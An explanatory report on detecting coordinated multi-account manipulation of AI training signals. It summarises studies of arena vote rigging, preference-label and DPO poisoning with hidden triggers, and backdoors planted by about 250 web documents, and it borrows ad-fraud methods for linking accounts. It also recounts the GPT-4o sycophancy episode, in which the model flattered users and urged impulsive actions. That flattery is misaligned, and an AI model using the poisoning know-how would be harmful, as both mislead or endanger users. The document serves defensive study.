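# Detecting Coordinated Multi-Account Influence on AI Training Signals

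## What outsiders contribute to AI training, and how one actor can pose as many

Coordinated multi-account influence on AI training is the use of many accounts or websites, under a common plan, to change what an AI model learns. It can work because developers rely on data from strangers. Some outsiders are paid to compare a chatbot's answers, others rate answers while using the chatbot, others vote on public ranking sites, and far more publish web pages that a developer's software later copies. A *training signal* is any outside data that changes a model or determines which model a developer keeps. If one person supplies such data under fifty names and the developer doesn't notice, the developer will count that person as fifty contributors.

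Developers disclose these sources in outline because the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, people's interactions with ChatGPT and the programming assistant Codex, and data created by OpenAI's vendors. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, has much the same entries and adds *preference data* (records of which of two or more answers a person judged better). Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). Neither breaks that figure down by source, so it is hard to tell from outside how much any one source matters.

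### Four routes into a model

A preference label usually comes from a paid annotator, who sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Cai and Li note in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that the major AI companies employ full-time teams for this work. The developer uses the labels to train a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A label therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, by shifting the reward model's scores, including those for answers that no annotator saw.

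To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for competitors who meet in pairs. Each competitor has a score, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the two scores and e is about 2.718. If model A scores 1 and model B scores 0, A wins with probability 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. Scores of 5 and 4 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

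In practice, software works backward from votes to scores. Suppose models A and B have been compared 1,000 times and A won 600. The gap between their scores that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 600/400, about 0.41. With a hundred models, the software searches for the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so a vote between A and B also slightly changes the scores of models that have been compared with either of them.

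*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that reward models are commonly produced by the same procedure. The competitors are then answers instead of models. Because new answers appear constantly, a neural network computes each score from the text instead of looking it up in a list. Training adjusts the network until the formula predicts the annotators' labels as well as it can.

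Ordinary users also supply ratings. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it occasionally asks users which of two answers is better. An episode in 2025 leaves little doubt that such ratings enter training. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

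User ratings also helped to decide the launch. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users approved of it. It is unclear how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings, since OpenAI had combined several changes and offered only an early assessment. OpenAI did not describe an attack, so honest users can apparently push a model in a bad direction just by clicking on what pleases them.

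The third channel is the *model arena*, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote to rank them. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry ranking and lets visitors vote as often as they like. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

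Arena votes reach developers in two ways, although a ranking is not itself training. Developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena tells visitors that their votes can influence which of these models move forward. According to Arena's *How It Works*, Arena also shares some of the feedback with developers to help them build better models.

Arena corrects for distortions it can see. In an entry for May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in votes from one type of session. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit to absorb the effect. It could do this because it knows which answer was on the left for every vote. It has no equivalent data on whether many apparently separate voters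 are the same person.

Publishing a web page requires no account. Once the page is online, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot or Common Crawl copies it. The developer then filters the collection for quality, removes duplicates, and trains the model to predict the remaining text. OpenAI's crawled material for GPT-6 Astra spans roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Although nobody votes on these pages, a claim can gain weight by appearing in many places, and removing duplicates is a weak defence against fifty sites that make the same claim in different words.

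### One operator, many contributors

Developers who pool contributions from many people usually assume that those people judged independently, so no one person has much influence. An *operator*, a person or organisation that controls several accounts or websites, can break that assumption. *Sybil accounts* are accounts that one operator presents as separate people. A *coordinated group* is any set of accounts or sites that act on a common plan, whether one operator runs them or several people collude.

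According to Wu and colleagues, an attacker can influence the training data by creating fake accounts, taking over real users' devices with malware, signing up as an annotator through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or bribing annotators who already work there. Reading labels one by one will not reliably expose this, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against, and a planted label may just look like an unusual taste.

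Careless annotators also spoil data, but in a different way. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness between 0 and 1, where 1 means choosing as people in general would and 0 means choosing at random. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, a user with attentiveness 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. Carelessness in this model only shifts the result towards an even split, whereas an operator shifts it towards a chosen winner. The operator's accounts may seem very attentive, since one that always votes for a strong model would look like an excellent annotator. Platforms usually check for careless workers with *gold questions*, which are tasks with known answers hidden among ordinary tasks. These do not suit user ratings, because users bring their own prompts.

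Honest people who agree are harder to distinguish from a coordinated group. The users who approved of the GPT-4o update seem to have all liked agreeable answers, and they didn't need a plan to push in the same direction. Admirers of a new model may all vote in an arena on the day of its release. A detector that checks only for agreement will flag them, and every honest contributor it flags is a *false positive*.

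A developer who openly submits several variants of a model to an arena is a separate case. Arena permits this, and the votes on each variant can come from real, independent visitors, regardless of how the practice affects the ranking.

### Forged and altered records

Bad contributions come in two forms, which *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) defines for leaderboards. A *forged record* is an added contribution that no honest process produced, such as a vote from a fake account. An *altered record* is a genuine contribution whose value somebody changed. The paper's example is a colluding annotator who judges a real task but changes the verdict.

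Altering a vote does more damage than forging one. In the earlier example, A beat B by 600 votes to 400. If an operator adds 100 forged votes for B, the count becomes 600 to 500 and the gap between the scores falls from 0.41 to 0.18. If the operator instead turns 100 of A's wins into wins for B, the count becomes 500 to 500 and the gap disappears, because each altered vote removes a win from A and adds one to B. Khosravi and Huo calculate how many bad records a claim about two models can withstand. For much the same reason, their method counts a record that an attacker has seen and changed about twice as heavily as a forged one.

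Altered records are probably also harder to find than forged votes, which come from accounts that somebody had to create and that have a sign-up date and a network address. An altered label may come from a real annotator who worked honestly for years and recently took a bribe.

### Why a platform cannot simply admit each person once

Checking identities, the obvious remedy, is difficult. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which concerns peer-to-peer networks, where many computers share work without a central server. Such a network may store a file on several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it. If a single machine poses as all of them, the extra copies do not protect the file.

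Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, the actual machine or person, from an *identity*, the name under which it appears. A system can observe only identities. It can check whether two of them belong to different entities by consulting a trusted agency, testing them directly, or relying on identities it has already accepted. Douceur assumes there is no trusted agency and examines what the other two methods can achieve.

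A direct test of whether accounts are separate entities has to use a task that one entity could not perform twice in the time allowed, such as a timed computational puzzle. An entity with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants. That limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the tests are run one after another, the entity can reuse the same resources for each new account and create an unlimited number of false identities.

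Vouching has similar gaps. If a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, ten dishonest entities can vouch for as many false identities as they like. Timing matters here too. If 1,000 honest participants each run their tests at different times, one weak entity can pass the tests of a separate group of ten under each name and end up with 100 identities.

Without an authority, a system is safe only if all entities have nearly equal resources and validate all identities simultaneously. If the system accepts vouching, it must also require more vouchers than there are dishonest entities. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. His proof assumes fairly little: participants begin as strangers, know one another only through messages, and have limited computing power.

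An AI developer or an arena is a central organisation, so unlike a peer-to-peer network it could act as the authority that certifies identities, but this is expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil accounts completely, but adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring one certificate per entity. In practice, somebody has to check identities by hand or in person, and also find and revoke those that are lost or stolen. This is conceivable for a few hundred annotators under contract, but not for everyone who might click a thumbs-up or own a website.

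Platforms therefore rely on partial substitutes. Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses certain email domains in place of an authority. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) say in *Solidago* that a World Health Organization address would typically qualify but a Proton Mail address would not, since anyone can easily create several. Users without a qualifying address can gain trust through vouching, and Tournesol caps how much trust any one user can hold. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang and colleagues, reports that Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users. Its developers, who worked with the researchers, were adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from bots.

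Like Douceur's resource tests, rate limits and reCAPTCHA make each extra account cost something, but an operator with more money can still afford more accounts. Even a perfect identity check would not catch a bribed annotator, who is one person with one account.

### What a detector can examine

Douceur's result is about what a system can establish when it admits a stranger. Once accounts start contributing, they leave more evidence, which a detector can combine with whatever the platform learned at sign-up.

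Some of the evidence concerns who is behind the accounts. It includes sign-up dates, network addresses, devices and payment details, or, for a website, its registration and hosting. A company that pays annotators may hold much of this information, while an arena that lets strangers vote holds much less. Shared details prove little by themselves, since colleagues in one office may share a network address.

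Some account activity is visible wherever people vote or rate. A detector can look at which models or answers the accounts favour, when they act and how often they appear together. Accounts show *lockstep behaviour* when many of them act on the same targets at nearly the same times. Detection is difficult when accounts are rarely active, because a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down twice a year leaves almost no pattern.

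Accounts run by one actor may also share phrases, errors or an unusual line of argument in their arena prompts, the chats around their ratings or the text of their web pages. For websites, the text may be the richest evidence available. But a bare vote has no text beyond its prompt, and an operator can use a chatbot to word every prompt differently.

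## How few contributions can change a model or a ranking

How sensitive a detector has to be depends on the smallest number of contributions that can do harm. An operator who needs a hundred thousand will probably leave obvious traces, while one who needs two hundred may leave hardly any. Researchers have estimated this number for arena votes, preference labels, user ratings and web pages, mostly by simulating extra votes or by training models on data they had corrupted themselves.

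### Arena votes

Huang and colleagues started from 1.7 million real votes on Chatbot Arena and simulated an operator trying to raise one model's ranking. They assumed the operator could recognise that model's answers 95% of the time without seeing its name, an accuracy they had reached in separate tests. The operator voted for the model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise left without voting. The researchers recomputed the Bradley-Terry ranking after every 1,000 chats.

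Moving the fifth-ranked model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to first place took 3,127 votes. The model in last place, 129th, rose four places with 381. Models with many honest votes are usually harder to move, and the Claude model had 47,703 while the last-place model had 2,443. The number of votes also depended on which models had to be overtaken. The Claude model needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third, where it had to pass a model with 77,509 votes.

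The operator needed 206,000 chats for the first move and 24,000 for the second, far more than the number of votes, because the arena picks the pairs and one model out of 129 appears in only about 1.6% of them. A platform that logs abandoned chats as well as votes therefore has more than 60 times as many events to examine as one that logs only votes. At the time, Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

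*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an operator who also uses the other 98% of chats, voting in nearly every comparison, including those without the target. These votes can raise the target's score because the software fits all the scores together. Suppose the target has met model X many times, and X then wins a vote against some third model. X's score goes up. The target's past results against X now count as results against a stronger opponent, so the target's best-fitting score rises a little too. The operator can also vote against the model just above the target whenever that model appears.

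With 20,000 votes, this strategy raised six test models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the operator used only the comparisons that included the target. The 4-place gain roughly agrees with Huang and colleagues' result of four places for 24,000 chats, since a vote in Min and colleagues' paper is the same as an interaction in Huang's. In another test, the target gained 5 or 6 places even though it never appeared in the operator's comparisons. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place at most.

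The 10-place gain depends on the operator knowing which models are answering. When the operator could not recognise the models in half of the comparisons, the gain fell to between 4 and 6 places. The target in these follow-up tests also began in 92nd place, and gains near the top could be smaller. The strategy still makes detection harder, because the votes no longer all favour one model.

Changing far fewer votes can alter a ranking if they are exactly the right ones. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang (a different Huang), Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, the model originally in second place had lost to a far weaker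 one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

The Bradley-Terry fit gives such upsets the most weight. If a model's score implies a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls the score down with a strength of 0.9, while a win pulls it up with a strength of 0.1. Deleting the loss therefore changes the net pull by 0.9, and turning it into a win changes it by 1 (0.9 + 0.1). For evenly matched models, deleting a loss or adding a win changes the net pull by 0.5, and turning a loss into a win again changes it by 1.

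Two votes mattered this much without any tampering, and an outside operator normally can't delete votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to added and reversed votes. On the same 57,477 votes, the leader changed after 3 reversals, 5 removals or 9 additions. The 5 removals are consistent with the earlier 2, because both teams used approximate searches that can miss a smaller set.

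Adding votes, which is what fake accounts do, was generally the least efficient of the three. On three of the seven datasets they examined, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no set of added votes, up to 5% of the data, that changed the leader. One of these was MT-Bench, which relies on expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found MT-Bench robust, since they had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.7%) to change the leader.

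Several differences between the studies explain why 9 votes were enough in one and 3,127 were needed in the other. The 9-vote study used a dataset with about one thirtieth as many votes, and its top two models were almost tied. Its search could also choose any comparison, whereas a visitor has to vote on the pair that the arena offers. An operator promoting a particular model on a large arena probably needs hundreds or thousands of votes, but a handful may decide which of two nearly tied models comes first.

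Some of this fragility arises because arenas rank models that the data cannot reliably tell apart. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their search but counted a swap only if the two models' confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible scores) no longer overlapped. Under this stricter test, the operator needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Small groups are therefore less of a threat to an arena that reports near-ties as ties.

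A developer can also reach a misleading rank without any false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck. The researchers, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, measured this effect by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

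If chance spreads the scores of identical copies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality and found larger gains, but they inconsistently report about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. No test of voters would catch this practice, since the voters are honest. The arena has to deal with it through its rules on which scores a developer must publish.

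### Preference labels

The best-known experiments on reward models date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Wu and colleagues reversed existing labels to promote or demote chosen outcomes. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time after reversing 0.3% of the labels in a language model's safety training data. In many of their other tests, which included simulated robot control and product recommendations, they had to reverse between 1% and 10% of the labels.

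Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added new pairs instead, to make the model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. A reward model trained on a set of 349,000 pairs alone preferred this kind of answer to people's original choice 65% of the time. Adding 3,500 pairs raised the figure to about 90%. In a smaller set of 44,000, adding 2,000 pairs raised it from 22% to 88%. Training then passed the bias on to the chatbot, and in most experiments a single round at least doubled how often it produced such answers.

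Many developers now skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, but the score of an answer comes from the chatbot's own probabilities:

score = β × ln(probability under the chatbot in training / probability under a fixed reference copy)

The developer chooses β, often 0.1. Suppose training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely as under the reference copy, and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. The scores are then 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 and −0.23. The gap is 0.46, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 61% chance of winning. Training continues to widen such gaps. A lower β lets the chatbot move further from the reference copy.

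In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found that corrupting as little as 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 pairs, could make a model give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. They compare this with the 4% or more that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr needed in 2024 for a similar attack through a reward model.

That comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker could do. The 0.5% result depended on picking the most influential pairs, and when pairs were picked at random, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. To find the influential pairs, the researchers first trained a copy of the model on clean data, which an outside operator usually could not do. A substitute model may not help much either, because the influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models tested. The effect at 0.5% was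 also partial, with GPT-4 rating the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.2 when the attacker corrupted 4% of the pairs.

Without a trigger, the attack needed much more data. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to corrupt 25% of the pairs to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random, even though they picked influential pairs. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* also used no trigger, yet 1% to 5% was enough, probably because the goals differ. An attacker who wants to make a model harmful in general has to outweigh thousands of honest labels that favour harmless answers, but few honest labels involve Coca-Cola.

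A model can also learn a planted preference without often acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned to prefer answers hostile to AI in nearly all of those pairs. On new prompts, their answers only partly reflected this preference. This may be because DPO rewards a gap in likelihood between two answers, which a model can widen by making the rejected answer less likely.

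Each of these percentages comes from one particular method, and a more skilled operator may need a smaller share. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the 2024 benchmark PoisonBench found that the effect of poisoning grows roughly log-linearly with the poisoned share, so even small shares had some effect. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a way to replace a set of reversed labels with a smaller set that produces the same reward function.

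Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied the same problem for a simplified form of DPO. Reversing a label shifts the training update by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, just as reversing an arena vote always counts as 1. Finding the fewest reversals therefore means finding the smallest set of these shifts that adds up to the desired change. In some cases, they can also prove that a given number of reversals cannot succeed.

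### User ratings

A user who rates a chatbot has less control than an annotator or a data supplier, because the chatbot writes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still teach a model something false. The simulated user got the model to state a false claim some of the time and gave a thumbs-up when it did. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), using a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

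One test used fake financial news. The model had to choose between a true and a false statement, and before the attack it chose the false one 34% of the time. A hundred malicious ratings were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. Even when the malicious ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false statement 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of malicious ratings. They attribute this to the malicious ratings all pushing the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

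The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000, it went back to its original answers about the news and an invented animal. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote a particular security flaw into 60% of its solutions. The model could presumably already produce that pattern and only had to use it more often, whereas an invented animal contradicted what it had learned.

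Fifty accounts could produce a hundred ratings by submitting two each. Those ratings would reveal little, but the accounts' chats must bring up the false claim, and a detector that analyzes the chats might flag the repetition.

### Web pages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is normal, and the largest read about 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

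The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers saw the same pattern in tests that used less compute. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

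Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is a narrow harm, and honest pages do little to counteract it because they almost never contain the phrase. An operator who wants a model to recommend a product or present a rumour as true may have to outweigh many honest pages on the subject, and Souly and colleagues did not test how many documents that would take. They also did not test whether the gibberish would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

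### Counts, shares and the size of a group

Whether the number of forged contributions or their share of the data matters more seems to depend on whether honest data counteract them. In an arena, honest votes do. If model A leads model B by 600 votes to 400, an operator needs 200 forged votes for B to draw level. If the lead is 6,000 to 4,000, the operator needs 2,000. More honest votes therefore protect a ranking, at least when the percentage gap between the models stays the same. Extra honest data protect very little against a secret trigger or an obscure false claim, because they are mostly about something else.

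It is unclear whether an attack on preference labels needs a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of pairs, because most of the studies report a share from one or two datasets. An attack that needs 0.5% of the pairs in one dataset might still need 0.5% in a dataset ten times as large. If it needs the same number of pairs instead, the 212 that worked against DPO would make up only 0.02% of a dataset of one million.

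If the number of planted documents needed to affect a model stays the same as datasets grow, those documents become harder to detect. Suppose a dataset of a million documents contains 250 planted ones. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents at random can expect to see two or three of them, but would most likely see none if the dataset had a billion documents. Automated detection also becomes less precise. If a detector catches all 250 but also flags 0.1% of honest documents, about a fifth of the documents it flags in the smaller dataset are planted, compared with about one in 4,000 in the larger one. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, but if they were, they would make up about one token in 24 million.

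These experiments counted contributions, but the number of accounts or sites behind them depends on how an operator divides the work. A few websites could hold 250 documents. In an arena, 206,000 chats spread over 100 accounts is more than 2,000 per account, which should stand out. Spread over 10,000 accounts, the same chats come to about 20 per account, which looks ordinary. Whether an operator can hide this way therefore depends largely on the price of an account.

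The studies used different models and different definitions of success, so the figures in the table are best read as orders of magnitude.

| Channel | Contributions needed | Share of the data | Kind of harm | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena votes | 3,127 votes, 206,000 chats | 0.18% of votes | Fifth-ranked model reaches first place | Huang and colleagues |
| Arena votes | 381 votes, 24,000 chats | 0.02% of votes | Last-placed model rises four places | Huang and colleagues |
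| Arena votes in nearly all comparisons | 20,000 votes | About 1% | Model rises about 10 places | Min and colleagues |
| Arena votes, ideal choice | 9 added or 3 reversed | 0.02% or 0.005% | New leader in a small dataset | Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
| Arena votes, no attacker | 2 removed | 0.003% | New leader in the same dataset | Huang, Shen and colleagues |
| Preference labels, reward model (2024) | 2,000 to 3,500 added pairs | 1% to 4.6% | Bias for or against a chosen name | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
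| Preference labels, DPO | About 212 altered pairs | 0.5% | Some harmful answers after a trigger | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
| User ratings | 100 ratings | 1% | False news preferred in multiple-choice tests | Hillel and colleagues |
| Web pages | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues |

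## Advertising fraud methods for linking accounts

Advertising networks, like AI developers, reward strangers for activity that they cannot check in person. A website owner, or *publisher*, earns money when visitors see or click ads on its pages, so a dishonest publisher can profit by sending fake visitors to its own site. These fake visitors need many network addresses and devices to pass for many people. Advertising networks have spent about two decades learning to trace such visitors back to one operator.

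### Routine and sophisticated fraud

The industry's main standard is the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). It covers *invalid traffic*, meaning visits and clicks that advertisers should not have to pay for, and divides it into two classes.

*General invalid traffic* is traffic that a network can catch with lists and simple checks. PPC Land's *Invalid traffic* gives the standard's seven kinds, which include visits from known data centres, crawlers, pages that a browser loaded in advance but nobody opened, and advertisements one pixel wide. *Sophisticated invalid traffic* passes these checks, and finding it takes advanced analysis, several pieces of evidence that agree, and human judgement.

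Companies agree much less about the sophisticated cases. David Gunzerath of the Media Rating Council told AdExchanger that companies may use different probabilistic techniques, so two of them can reach different verdicts. Microsoft Advertising's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* acknowledges that the company will probably miss some invalid clicks, because nobody can always know who a user is or what they intend.

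An arena can copy advertising's general fraud checks with little change, such as discarding votes from data-centre addresses and votes that arrive before anyone could have read the answers. Chatbot Arena already filtered out votes that mentioned model names, according to Huang and colleagues' study of arena voting. These checks don't catch an operator who votes at a human pace from home computers. To do that, a platform has to find out which accounts the same operator controls.

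### Comparing the visitors of two sites

In *DETECTIVES*, Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2007) developed a method for finding publishers who share fake visitors, and tested it at Fastclick, an advertising network. Sharing lets fraudsters earn more without getting more computers. Suppose two fraudsters control 1,000 computers each, and each computer already clicks on its owner's site as often as it can without looking suspicious. If they share their computers, each site can receive clicks from all 2,000, and no computer has to exceed that limit on either site.

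Swapping leaves a trace, because the two sites now have nearly the same visitors. For each site, Metwally and colleagues collected the set of network addresses that had visited it. They then measured the overlap between two sets, A and B, with the Jaccard coefficient:

J(A, B) = addresses in both sets / addresses in at least one set

Suppose site A has 1,000 visiting addresses, site B has 800, and 200 appear in both. There are 1,600 different addresses in total, so the overlap is 200 / 1,600, or 12.5%.

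People in one town or with one hobby visit the same sites, so Metwally and colleagues measured how much sites on the network usually overlap, rather than how much they would overlap by chance. They flagged pairs above a threshold, which they recommend starting at 10%. Chance would be a poor baseline because it assumes that visitors are random. If the two sites in the example drew their visitors at random from 10 million addresses, they would share 1,000 × 800 / 10,000,000 = 0.08 addresses on average, so sharing 200 would be practically impossible.

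In a log of 54 million visits and clicks, 98.94% of pairs overlapped by less than 1%. The researchers had already removed addresses that visited 1,000 or more sites, since these probably belonged to internet providers or to offices where hundreds of computers share one address. When they removed every address that had visited ten or more sites, the share rose to 99.98%.

A network of 50,000 sites, which the researchers consider average, has 1.25 billion site pairs, and comparing them all directly takes too long. They instead put all visitor addresses in a random order and note which one comes first for each site. The chance that two sites have the same first address equals their Jaccard coefficient. With 423 random orders, the share of matches should be within 4 percentage points of that coefficient, at 95% confidence.

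Several settings produced useful results. With a limit of 40 sites per address and a threshold of 50%, the method flagged 406 pairs, all from one group of 29 sites in which every site overlapped with every other. With a limit of 50 and a threshold of 60%, it flagged 680 pairs. These included pairs from the same group of 29, a group of 22 that shared 15 sites with it, and eight smaller groups.

Metwally and colleagues found strong evidence of fraud for more than 93% of the flagged sites. Some of that evidence did not involve addresses. For example, most groups had joined the network around the same date, and some clicks came from pages that did not carry the network's advertisements. Nobody counted the fraudulent sites that the method missed, so it is unclear how many groups went undetected.

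A large group can lower its overlap by sharing less. If there are Q fraudsters and each shares their computers with only q of the others, chosen at random, the expected overlap between two sites is

J = q(q + 1) / (2(Q − 1) + q(2Q − q − 3))

With 100 fraudsters who each share with ten others, this gives 110 / 2,068, or about 5%. Each site still receives clicks from 11 times as many computers as its owner controls. A threshold of 1% would catch the group, but if 0.02% of honest pairs exceed it, a network of 50,000 sites would also produce 250,000 false alarms.

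Looking for whole groups instead of pairs reduces false alarms. Five sites form ten pairs, and if each pair had a 10% chance of being flagged by mistake, the chance of all ten being flagged by mistake would be one in 10 billion. The researchers' calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. They often won't be, because five sites popular at one university would all overlap for the same innocent reason.

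For AI data, a detector would have to compare accounts instead of sites. Comparing the voters behind two models would reveal little, since an arena shows every visitor many models. Two accounts that both log in from the same home, office and hotel probably belong to one person or to two people who travel together. An annotator who works daily for months builds up this kind of login history. An arena visitor may have only one address, so the overlap with another account is either 0% or 100%, and two flatmates look the same as one operator with two accounts.

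### The 3ve case

IP address overlap helps only if fake visitors keep using the same addresses. The operators of 3ve, a fraud scheme that grew rapidly in 2017, could keep replacing theirs. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and White Ops, a security company that helped investigate the scheme, estimates that 3ve produced 3 billion to 12 billion or more requests for advertising bids a day at its peak. The operators controlled over a million addresses, held more than 60,000 accounts for selling advertising space, and counterfeited more than 10,000 websites.

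The scheme had three parts that at first looked unrelated. In one, servers in data centres generated fake visits and sent them through infected home computers or hijacked addresses. In another, the infected computers loaded counterfeit pages in hidden windows. The third used data-centre addresses. Schneier points out in *Massive Ad Fraud Scheme Relied on BGP Hijacking* that fraud on this scale from about a thousand servers would normally have been conspicuous, but the borrowed addresses disguised it.

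A blocklist of 3ve's IP addresses would have been out of date within days and would have shut out innocent households. According to White Ops' *How to Request 3ve IPs* (2018), the scheme added 30,000 to 40,000 addresses a day at its peak, and a person and a bot could use the same address at the same time.

Evidence from the devices was more useful. Google and White Ops could recognise 3ve's traffic but did not know how the scheme worked until they obtained malware samples that matched the bots' behaviour. The samples, from two known malware families, did not run on the investigators' machines at first because they checked for security software and accepted instructions only on computers with certain internet providers in certain regions.

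Browser evidence was less reliable because the bots imitated mouse movements and clicks, and suppressed the code that verification companies attach to advertisements to check whether a person is watching. However, the investigators noticed the suppression and used it as a clue.

Routing data can expose hijacked IP addresses. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and the protocol relies largely on trust. A dishonest network operator can announce a route to somebody else's addresses and then use them as its own. Because these announcements are visible to other networks, an investigator can see when a block of addresses registered to one company starts being routed to an unexpected network.

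Google and White Ops delayed blocking what they found, letting the operators believe that nobody had noticed. Meanwhile, they studied how the parts fitted together and quietly assembled a group of companies to act together. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice announced criminal charges, and the group disabled the infrastructure. An AI platform faces a similar choice, because banning each fake account immediately limits the damage but also shows the operator which accounts the platform can recognise.

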